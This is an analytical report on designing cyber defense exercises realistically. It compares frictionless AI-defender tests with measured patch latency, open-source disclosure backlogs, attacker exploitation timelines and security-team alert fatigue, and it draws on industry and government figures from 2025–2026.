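Tests with no defender and tests with a very strong one are more useful when both use the same attacker and network, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. On its 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 flags with no defender and none against a defender with root access on every machine. An ordinary security team would probably have fallen between those results, though a team that made a bad enough mistake could do worse than no team. A hospital can't learn much about its own risk from a gap of 20 flags out of 30, and narrowing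 that gap requires realistic figures for how slowly defenders act and how much they miss.

Adding an AI defender to an attack test doesn't supply those figures. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. AISI planned in April to provide real-time response on its Zero Energy range. If it does this by giving an AI model control of every machine without needing anyone's approval, the range will no longer make defenders too weak, but it will be open to the first complaint instead.

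## The case for testing defenders without human delays

Some researchers deliberately leave human delays out of their tests, mainly so that they can measure what a model can do without also measuring the organization around it, including its queues and approvals. A newer argument is that AI defenders will soon eliminate these delays, so an exercise based on human teams would become outdated. The measurement argument could be right even if human delays remain, but the newer one depends on how quickly people now repair software, which can be checked using figures from 2026.

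### Separating skill from circumstances

Suppose two AI models defend the same network, and one writes a working fix in ten minutes while the other needs two hours. If the exercise then makes both wait three weeks for a scheduled outage, the attacker gets in both times and the models get the same score, which hides the difference the test was meant to find. The delay also ties the result to one kind of organization, since three weeks may be realistic for a hospital but far too long for a cloud company that updates its servers every day.

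Balassone and colleagues used a 15-minute contest to answer papers which argue that AI favors attackers, partly because repairs cost more than attacks and take a long time to reach real systems, especially in hospitals. They agreed that such delays "unquestionably exist" in companies, but defended giving both roles the same machine and the same time limit so that the result would reflect how hard each job is for the model.

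A test without delays is also easier to reuse. If researchers record when the defender noticed the attack and when it had a working fix, a hospital or a cloud company can add its own waiting times afterward. Nobody can recover the detection and fix times from a single score that mixes skill and waiting.

This works only if a delay changes when people act but not what they do, and often it changes both. A defender who can't patch until Sunday might switch off the vulnerable feature on Thursday, and an attacker with three weeks inside a network will look for things that an attacker with 15 minutes never gets to. Setting the delay to zero is also an assumption, and it favors the defender because repairs count immediately.

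Balassone and colleagues also called for test beds that add frictions step by step and for studies that time both sides' progress. The run without delays then serves as a baseline for measuring the effect of each added friction. Their argument therefore supports running the frictionless test first, but gives little support for running it alone.

### The claim that human-paced defense is finished

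Mayoral-Vilches (2026) goes much further in *Certifying Ghosts*, declaring that "static, human-paced security is finished". He co-wrote the contest study and works at Alias Robotics, which sells AI defenders. The paper is about a European Union law on the security of connected products, not exercises. But if he is right, exercise designers who measure how slowly human teams work are collecting figures that will soon be misleading.

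The law is based on the assumption that a manufacturer has time to repair a flaw before attackers use it. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 published flaws paired with the attack programs that exploit them. In 2018, a working attack typically appeared 771 days after a flaw became public. The median gap fell to 68 days by 2021, about five by 2023, and zero in 2025. Attackers now also have AI that can search for flaws all day at low cost. He argues that a defender who makes repairs on a monthly schedule can't keep up, and that only another AI can, by continually probing the product, watching for intruders and responding at the attacker's speed.

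The 771-day figure and the later figures show that attackers have become faster, but not that defenders have. If defenders are still slow, their delays matter more against a faster attacker, and an exercise that leaves those delays out becomes less realistic.

Some of Mayoral-Vilches's evidence for capable AI defenders comes from the contest and from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, where no one had to wait for permission or a scheduled outage. Tests without human delays can't show that those delays are disappearing. He also expects people to keep supervising the agents, and in his projection, which he calls illustrative, human capacity to assess and repair flaws stays roughly flat while AI finds more and more of them.

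### Finding flaws and writing fixes

Repairing a flaw takes six steps: finding it, writing a fix, reviewing the fix, releasing it, installing it on the affected machines and verifying that it works there. AI has clearly shortened the first two.

The best-known early evidence is the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven teams' autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of code in the final, where the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of those flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the code. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C code.

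That was August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, 14 of them serious, during a two-week collaboration with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla then used the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of the browser.

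Newer commercial tools also help write patches. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product that scans a company's code, explains each flaw and drafts patch instructions for the user to work through. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks.

The British government tried something similar on its own published code in 2026. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons across nine organizations, which produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. One of the worst weaknesses allowed an outsider to run code in the automation behind an important digital service by posting a specially written comment. The organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses.

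The £13,000 excludes the cost of staff, who did much of the work. One team passed each project through six AI stages that challenged each other's conclusions, and then a person checked every line. The case study reports that the models produced findings far faster than people could confirm them, and that the findings still had to go through the ordinary patch queue before they could be fixed.

### Reviewing, and the backlog at Project Glasswing

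Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, has the most detailed public record of what happens next. It gives companies access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic itself also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after each project's code. Outsiders can count results only for this open-source work.

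The table compares the May figures from Anthropic's dashboard with those that Anthropic (2026) published there in November. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. "Patched upstream" means the project itself has fixed the flaw.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
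| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532, so reports arrived more than six times as fast as fixes. Not every report needs a fix, and some are too recent for a fix to be due, since the usual deadline is 90 days. Even so, the number of unpatched reports has roughly tripled.

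VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, published a much lower number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) reported the figure in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are a subset of the dashboard's 629. The dashboard includes every flaw for which a project has produced a fix, whether or not the maintainer ever replied.

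*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patched flaws on the September dashboard. By that count, maintainers fixed 208 more in about two months, not 15. The ledger's count is 0.6% of all candidates, while the dashboard's count is 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers. The second percentage is the fairer measure of how fast maintainers work, because they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, but it is still low. At the autumn rate, clearing the existing backlog would take more than three years.

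People slow the process at two points. Anthropic has outside security firms reproduce many of the flaws and judge how serious they are before it reports them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it is holding back confirmed flaws for lack of capacity.

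The second wait is at the project itself. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. That is about 450 times as long as DARPA's 45 minutes, but a patch in that contest only had to satisfy the scoring rules, whereas a maintainer is responsible for the change afterward. Górny (2026), a Linux packager, says in *The next circle of security hell* that maintainers must check whether submitted fixes work and whether they break something else. An AI-written fix therefore saves the maintainer some writing but adds to the reviewing.

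Anthropic avoided the first wait for 3,225 of its 5,087 reports by sending them directly to maintainers without the outside check. Its *OSS Scanner*, a service launched in October, sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that ask for them. Maintainers then have to do the checking themselves. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck. The models' severity ratings are not much help in sorting the reports. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, Garrity found.

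AI finds flaws so quickly that it has lengthened the queue for the people who review them. At least for now, it has added delay at this step, contrary to the argument that AI removes delay.

Companies that own their code have patched more flaws. By the day in May when open-source projects had patched 97 of the reported flaws, Claude Security's customers had patched more than 2,100 with a less capable model. The two groups differ in size and in the flaws they face, so the ratio means little. But Anthropic's explanation for the gap is believable. A company can change its own code, while an outside finder has to go through volunteers. Repair time seems to depend at least as much on who controls the software as on which model wrote the fix.

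### Releasing, installing and verifying

A fix can pass review and still not reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses what Nisimi, a security researcher, calls backport gaps, where a project has fixed a flaw in its main development copy but not in a version it has released to users. These gaps used to be hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a related warning from Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A public fix that few users can install is a very good clue of this kind.

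The Glasswing figures may not show some of these gaps. The dashboard defines "patched upstream" as a fix that maintainers have created and released, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* refers only to a patch that "has landed", which could mean that it has reached the development copy but has not been released.

Some large companies are releasing more fixes than before. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. This is progress, but it gives every customer more to install. Anthropic warns that when it counts a flaw as patched, the patch may not be widely installed, and installation can take much longer than all the earlier steps.

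The evidence is weakest for verification. A model can test its own fix on a copy of the software in minutes, but somebody still has to confirm that the fix is running on the right machines and that their services still work. The public Glasswing counts cover only the steps before this confirmation.

Writing a fix faster saves only the time spent writing it. Suppose a repair takes 30 days: three to write the fix, five to review it, four to release it and 18 to install and verify it. An AI that writes the fix in 45 minutes cuts the total to about 27 days. To get below a week, the organization would have to change how it reviews, releases and installs software, which a better model doesn't do by itself.

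So an exercise designer could reasonably set the time for finding and writing close to zero, particularly for a company that maintains its own code, but would need a reason to do the same for the other four steps. Old figures for human teams can be too high or too low, since AI may have halved one wait while doubling another. It is safer to date each figure and apply it to a single step than to use one total for "patching".

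### Responding without waiting for a fix

The six steps leave out the best part of Mayoral-Vilches's argument, which is that a defender can sometimes block a connection or shut down a service instead of applying a patch. An AI might do this in seconds.

Mayoral-Vilches tested the idea on two robots, using his company's AI defender together with a firewall and other protections. With these defenses, an AI attacker achieved 14% of its objectives on a humanoid robot, down from 79%, and 8% on a robotic lawn mower, down from 75%. The paper gives response times of under eight and under twelve seconds, but describes them as illustrative.

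On the humanoid, the defender replaced encryption keys shared by the manufacturer's entire fleet, which few companies would let a program do without asking. The mower came to a safe halt. An owner can accept an unmowed lawn much more easily than a hospital can accept two wards being cut off from their medication lists. These results show that the AI can act quickly, but they don't show how quickly an organization will allow it to act.

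Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents on a national scale to find weaknesses and contain attacks, not necessarily with a person involved. The agents would work within limits set by system owners, government bodies or regulators. The NCSC is developing the project with the government's science and technology department. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledges that it faces "significant delivery challenges".

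People at security companies, who have products to sell, were more specific. Michael Adjej of Illumio said that old equipment and patching timelines would keep defense from running "at true machine speed in practice". Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to all the findings, a fair question after Glasswing. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse pointed out that many organizations are exposed through weak passwords and bad settings rather than software flaws.

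One of the shield's planned functions is to block malicious web addresses across the country. Blocking an address needs no software release or visit to a server room, so an exercise could reasonably let an AI defender do it in seconds. But the exercise should make that defender wait for a patch to a hospital's ten-year-old scanner.

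## How long security fixes take to reach running systems

Most public figures on how long security fixes take to reach running systems come from companies that sell vulnerability scanners, software that checks machines for known flaws. These delays matter because attackers use them. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, exploiting a software flaw is now the most common way in, at 31%. Misuse of login details, previously the most common, has fallen to 13%.

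### Medians, tails and machines that never get the fix

Verizon looked at flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. Organizations have more reason to fix these than any others. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% in the previous year's report, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample was more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. The median organization had about 50% more of these flaws to patch in 2025 than the 11 it had a year earlier. Since organizations did not fully fix roughly three quarters of the flaws, the 43-day median presumably covers only the fixes they completed.

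*The Broken Physics of Remediation* is a longer analysis by Qualys, a scanner company that supplied some of Verizon's data. It follows more than a billion of Qualys' own records, from over 10,000 organizations, through four yearly cycles. Each record is one listed flaw on one machine. In the latest cycle, which ended in October 2025, 68% of the records were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw, 35% after four weeks and 9% after a year. The previous cycle was better, at 60%, 27% and 5%. Among the records that closed, the median time from detection to repair was only nine days.

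Qualys's nine days and Verizon's 43 days measure different things. Qualys counts single machines, while Verizon's figure is for an organization fixing all its affected machines, which depends on the slowest one. Suppose that half of a company's machines get a fix within nine days, half of the rest in the next nine, and so on. With 20 affected machines, the median wait for the last one is about 44 days. The same reasoning applies to the completion rates. If each machine has a 91% chance of getting the fix, a company with 14 of them fixes them all only 27% of the time. These calculations assume that machines are independent, which isn't true of real machines in one company, but the gap between the two studies is about the size one would expect.

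The median also doesn't show how long the slower half of repairs take. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used set of Java tools, the average repair took 266 days, more than five times the median. Work on the machines that are still unfixed late in a cycle nearly stops. Between day 280 and day 364 of the latest cycle, the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Qualys attributes this remainder, about 47 million records, to causes such as old equipment, unclear ownership and systems too important to interrupt.

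Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the worse results of 2025 to a larger volume of work. He notes that the nine-day median did not change while the number of records grew by 78%, so teams worked as fast as before but had more to do. He also repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light", or upper limit, for repair processes that depend on people. Abbasi leads threat research at Qualys, which sells automated repair as the way past that limit.

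Its own figures suggest a second cause. Qualys timed each repair from two starting points, CISA's listing of the flaw and the scanner's first detection of it on that machine. The share still open after a week rose by 8.1 points when counted from the listing, but by only 1.9 points when counted from detection. Most of the first-week slowdown therefore came from a change in when organizations found flaws relative to the listing, more than from slower repairs afterward. CISA may have listed flaws sooner after their disclosure, or scanners may have found them later. The published figures aren't enough to determine which.

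### Differences between devices and sectors

The nine-day median mostly reflects ordinary computers, because a company with 50,000 laptops contributes 50,000 records for one Windows flaw but only one record for a flaw in its gateway. Qualys also examined 52 prominent flaws individually, and some of those in network equipment and servers took far longer to fix. The median repair took 232 days for a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, the software on many routers and switches, and 231 days for one in F5's traffic-management devices. It took 530 days for a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Qualys chose the 52 because it had a full history of the attacks on them, so they are probably more notorious than the average listed flaw, which would have given defenders more reason to fix them quickly.

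Comparable figures for hospitals and industrial plants are harder to find. Tenable, another scanner company, examined a 2024 flaw that spies had exploited in Cisco security devices. Energy and utilities, education, and shipping and transportation were among the slowest sectors to fix it, but one flaw is not enough to establish a general rate. Verizon reports that 20% of healthcare breaches and 38% of manufacturing breaches began with an exploited flaw, but these percentages also depend on how often attackers tried and what other mistakes the victims made. For designing a hospital exercise, the figures for the hospital's type of gateway would be more useful than the healthcare percentage.

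### What each kind of data misses

A scanner covers only the machines it has been set to scan, so the hardware that the hospital group inherited with its two clinics would be missing from the count. Qualys also removed records marked as ignored, disabled or deleted. These could include flaws marked "ignored" because an owner gave up on the machine, so the true share of machines that never get a fix may be above 9%. Qualys warns that the tail may also look better than it is because flaws listed late in a cycle could be followed for less than a year.

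Customer data is also biased because it covers only organizations that have bought a product for finding flaws. Organizations that haven't are probably slower to apply fixes. Internet-wide scans would include them, but can't detect anything behind a firewall.

Surveys can cover machines that no scanner reaches. However, the person who fills in the form may know the company's 14-day target better than how long it actually takes to patch, and a company with nobody in charge of patching is unlikely to respond. Most of these gaps make patching look faster than it is.

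Neither of Qualys's clocks starts on the day the fix comes out, so neither measures patch latency exactly. When CISA lists a flaw months after the patch, a machine repaired a week after the listing counts as a seven-day repair. Owners had fixed 12% of the latest records before CISA listed the flaw.

### Official deadlines

The strictest general deadline in the United States comes from CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order issued to civilian federal agencies in June 2026. For the most serious flaws, agencies now have three calendar days to fix the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason for the order.

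According to the Taiwanese news report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an agency's deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the machine faces the internet, whether CISA has listed the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full or only partial control. Agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw on an internet-facing machine if the attack can be automated or gives full control. For other combinations, they have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. Previously, CISA usually allowed 14 to 21 days for listed flaws. In its announcement, CISA (2026) also told agencies to defer lower-risk repairs, which is a sensible way to get the urgent ones done in time.

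CISA has since set short deadlines. DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such order on Tuesday, October 27, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is the programming language behind many websites.

It is too early to know how often agencies meet the new deadlines, since they have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the directive fully. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules. Under the old rules, the government sector took far longer than allowed to fix the Cisco flaw that Tenable examined, averaging 116 days against CISA's seven-day deadline. A few very slow machines may have raised that average, and Tenable's "government" may include cities, states and foreign bodies that CISA can't give orders to.

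Qualys's records give a rough idea of how everyone else would do. About 86% were open on the day of the listing and 68% a week later, so around four in five would have missed a three-day deadline, though most of these organizations had no such deadline. Federal agencies can also comply by unplugging the machine, so an agency could comply perfectly while still patching slowly.

### How soon attackers arrive

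Attackers are also making more use of flaws that already have a patch. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to fast attacks on high-risk flaws rather than a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the vendor knows about them (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They think AI may be making it easier to work out what a patch repaired by comparing the program before and after it. Google saw one group of attackers exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

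Most flaws never attract attackers. According to the same news report, CISA had counted more than 67,000 newly published flaws in 2026 by September, so Google's 141 are about one in 500. The deadlines and repair figures above concern this small, dangerous minority.

Averages for the time from disclosure to first attack differ between sources and need careful reading. Google's estimate for 2025, cited by Qualys, is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, puts the 2025 average at one week after disclosure and this year's at one day, according to Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. The 2025 figures probably differ because the sources include different flaws and don't treat zero-days the same way. A single zero-day that attackers used long before disclosure can change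 an average substantially. Attackers used one of the Windows flaws in Qualys's list 182 days before its disclosure, which offsets 26 flaws first used a week after disclosure.

Individual cases show that a flaw can be dangerous before defenders can start patching it. Coker reports that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw disclosed in October, began 19 minutes after the announcement, and that Amazon had already seen one attempt four days before it. Schneier (2026) notes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that Anil Madhavapeddy's warning about public clues came from experience. His own agents found a flaw from a rough idea of it, so he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

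### The PaperCut campaign

The most detailed recent case involves PaperCut, print-management software that many schools run on their own servers. SC Media reports that the company issued emergency patches on Thursday, August 27, 2026, for two flaws that attackers were already using. By then, PaperCut had confirmed incidents at customers, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

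The following Monday, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on the same flaws with the help of AI. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the timeline. The attacker downloaded the versions of the software from before and after the patch, compared them, and developed and tested an attack. The attacker broke into a first real victim, in Australia, a little under four hours after creating an empty workspace, and took over its whole network about two hours later.

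The next morning, hundreds of AI agents attacked in parallel and got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. By Wednesday afternoon, the campaign had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organizations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the installations and healthcare for eight, though GreyNoise thinks this reflects PaperCut's customer base more than the attacker's choice of targets.

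All of the victims had at least four days to patch before the attack, but two of those days were a weekend. The four days also depended on when this attacker started. The technical work took four hours, so an attacker who started on the Thursday could have been inside the first victim's systems that evening. An exercise based on this case would be too generous if it gave defenders four days to patch.

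GreyNoise's data covers victims but not those who escaped, so it can't show what share of PaperCut's customers had patched in time. It does show that defenses other than patching the print server mattered. A Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attacker at one target, and the attacker gained administrator control of the entire network at only 12 organizations. That number isn't a reliable measure of the others' defenses, since the attacker never followed up on many of the break-ins. At some victims, the agents moved from the print server to full control through two Windows flaws from 2021 that the owners still hadn't patched.

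### A formula for the share still exposed

The speed of patching and the arrival of attackers can go into one formula. Let c be the share of machines that never get the fix, and let h be the half-life among the rest, meaning the number of days in which half of them get it. The share still exposed t days after the fix comes out is

S(t) = c + (1 − c) · 2^(−t/h).

The remediation half-life is the time by which half of all affected systems have the fix. It equals h when c is zero and is longer than h when some systems never get the fix. If more than half never get it, the half-life is never reached.

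If c = 0 and h = 30, every machine eventually gets the fix, and half have it within a month. An attacker who arrives on day 4, as in the PaperCut campaign, finds 91% of machines exposed. Arriving on day 1 instead of day 7 raises the share from 85% to 98%. That gain is smaller than talk of one-minute attacks might suggest, because patching is so slow that most machines are still exposed after a week. Small improvements by defenders also make little difference in the first days. To leave only 10% of machines exposed on day 4, defenders would need a half-life of about 29 hours.

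By day 90 the share of hosts still exposed has fallen to 12.5%, but an attacker often needs only one. If an organization has ten hosts, each with an independent 12.5% chance of still being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%.

Hosts in the same organization are not independent, however, because the same team patches them with the same tool on the same night, or the same change board postpones all of them. In the extreme case, one organization in eight has patched none of its ten hosts and the other seven have patched all of theirs. The average share of unpatched hosts is still 12.5%, but the chance that an organization has an exposed host is also 12.5%, far below the 74% for independent hosts.

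The formula can also understate an organization's risk. Suppose every organization has nine well-maintained hosts and one old server that nobody is willing to patch. Only about 10% of hosts are exposed, yet every organization has a way in. The formula gives an average over many machines, so estimating the risk to one organization also requires knowing which machines belong to it.

The table tests the shape of the curve against Qualys's records. The second column shows the share still open in the latest cycle, with time counted from CISA's listing. The third uses the formula with c = 9% and h = 15.5 days, which match the measured shares after four weeks and after a year. The last column varies the formula by splitting repairable machines into two groups. Of all machines, 63% have a half-life of 7 days, 29% have a half-life of 75 days, and 8% never get the fix.

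| Days since listing | Measured | One half-life | Two half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 76% | 67% |
| 28 | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| 91 | 21% | 11% | 21% |
| 182 | 13% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

With one half-life, the formula makes repairs too slow in the first week and much too fast afterward. At three months it gives about half the exposure that Qualys measured. Real repairs slow down because owners fix the easy machines first. Using two half-lives, one for a faster group and one for a slower group, fits far better, but the close match is weak evidence because this version has four adjustable numbers and only five measurements to fit. The two-half-life version is also wrong at the start, since owners had closed about 14% of the records by the end of the listing day. The simple formula is good enough for an exercise set in the first month, but an exercise about an attacker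 using a flaw that is several months old needs the slower group as well.

### What an exercise with instant patching assumes

When an exercise lets a repair take effect as soon as the defender orders it, S(t) drops to zero on the first day. For flaws that attackers are known to use, the measured share of unpatched systems is still about a third after four weeks. If all 30 machines on the network from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran the affected software, about ten would still be open on average. These would probably be clustered, such as every server that one department owns. Using AI to write fixes faster would do little to change this.

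The realistic delay depends on the machine. Nine days is reasonable for a laptop whose owner eventually patches it, but far too short for a router, where the evidence suggests months. Some machines should stay unpatched for the entire exercise, and their owners may not know it. The 2021 flaws in the PaperCut campaign went unpatched in this way, as did the flaw behind the Equifax breach until it was too late to prevent the breach.

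Assuming that defenders patch instantly distorts an exercise less when no patch exists yet. Attackers had exploited half of Qualys's 52 prominent flaws before anyone disclosed them, and at that stage teams that patch quickly are as exposed as teams that patch slowly. An exercise based on such a flaw should withhold the patch from everyone and test what defenders do without it, such as blocking outside connections or switching the service off. CISA accepts some of these measures in place of a patch, though a school that switches off its print server on Thursday evening to avoid the PaperCut attacker on Monday can't print until someone installs the fix.

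## How many alerts a security team can examine

A hospital that can't patch its gateway for three weeks has to detect anyone who breaks in through it, and the first sign is usually an alert. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention and accuracy caused by too many alerts, covers two problems that an idealized defender doesn't have. Analysts leave some alerts unopened because their shift ends before they reach them, and they misjudge others, for example by mistaking a real attack for a backup job. Hiring more people helps with the unopened alerts but does much less about the misjudged ones.

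### Alert volumes and false alarms

Published volumes range from about 100 alerts a day to more than 100,000. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115 million network alerts that one real SOC collected between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 79,000 a day. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports much lower volumes from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for investigating alerts. The median organization received roughly 100 alerts a day, while a few very large ones pulled the average close to 1,000.

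Much of this difference probably comes from counting alerts at different stages. Sensors produce raw alerts, and other software merges related ones and passes on only some. The useful number for an exercise is how many alerts reach a person.

Most alerts turn out to be harmless. The best-known figure, 99%, is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. It comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

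The interviews are more useful for understanding the causes. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", where the detection rule worked correctly but the activity was legitimate. One SOC's customer sold furniture, apparently including a drop-leaf table. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack would look the same.

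Better detection software can do little about benign triggers, because telling them from attacks takes knowledge of the particular business. An earlier interview study found, by contrast, that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, perhaps because some of them did not count benign triggers as false. Alahmadi and colleagues did their work before AI models were common in SOCs, so it is better evidence of why alerts go off than of how teams handle them in 2026.

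### What surveys show about capacity

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* reports that the most common size for a security operations center (SOC) team is two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock (Crowley, 2025). The SANS Institute, a security training organization, repeated the survey in 2026 with 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives. Practitioners complained of too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context for acting on them (SANS, 2026). No single challenge dominated. The most common answer, a lack of skilled staff, came from only 14% of practitioners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*.

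SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that an organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. The arithmetic is right, but it treats every alert as a separate job, whereas a sensible team would handle 200 alerts from the same backup server together.

Prophet's respondents said they left about 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average. An alert waited 55 minutes before anyone picked it up, and a thorough investigation then took about 75 minutes. Sixty percent said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. These figures are self-reported, and the company has an interest in showing a large backlog. But the true share of missed attacks could also be higher, because a team learns that an unopened alert was real only if the attack is discovered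 another way. Forty percent had also switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they couldn't investigate the alerts it produced, and the count excludes alerts that disabled rules would have raised.

### Whether analysts recognize a real attack

Experiments can measure misjudgments better than surveys because the experimenter knows which alerts are real. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, had university volunteers, many of them computing students, play junior analysts. Each volunteer judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 86%, which is closer to working conditions. The analysis covers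 51 people.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real attacks escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% comes from the higher proportion of false alarms, not from worse judgment. Suppose an analyst always escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. With 25 of each, that analyst escalates 20 real attacks and 5 false alarms, so 80% of the escalations are right. With 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, the same analyst escalates about 5.6 real attacks and 8.6 false alarms, so only 39% are right. The share of correct decisions barely differed between the groups, but the median volunteer in the second group took about 40% longer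 over the whole task, so false alarms use up time even when they don't make people less accurate.

The experiment found no significant difference in how many real attacks people caught. This is only weakly reassuring, because each person in the second group saw just seven real attacks and the mean still fell by nine points. Real attacks are also far rarer in a working SOC than in the experiment. Layman and Roden mention an earlier phishing experiment in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

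Other professions have the same difficulty, known as the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and transport security officers also miss more when targets are rare. Reading logs is different from scanning images of baggage, so the factor of four may not apply to security analysts, but they probably also miss more when attacks are rare.

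Attention also fades with time. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that an experienced analyst's ability to spot threats can start to decline in under 20 minutes. The main evidence is a US Air Force laboratory task in which 20 people watched for three memorized network addresses while monitoring a graph. The review criticizes the task for being much simpler than real work and for using 40-minute sessions, which are much shorter than a real shift.

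*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) is the closest study of working analysts. Twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC judged six cases from that SOC's own alarms. They judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. The 83% covers both real problems and false alarms, so it is not the share of attacks they would catch. Six cases are also a much lighter load than a normal queue.

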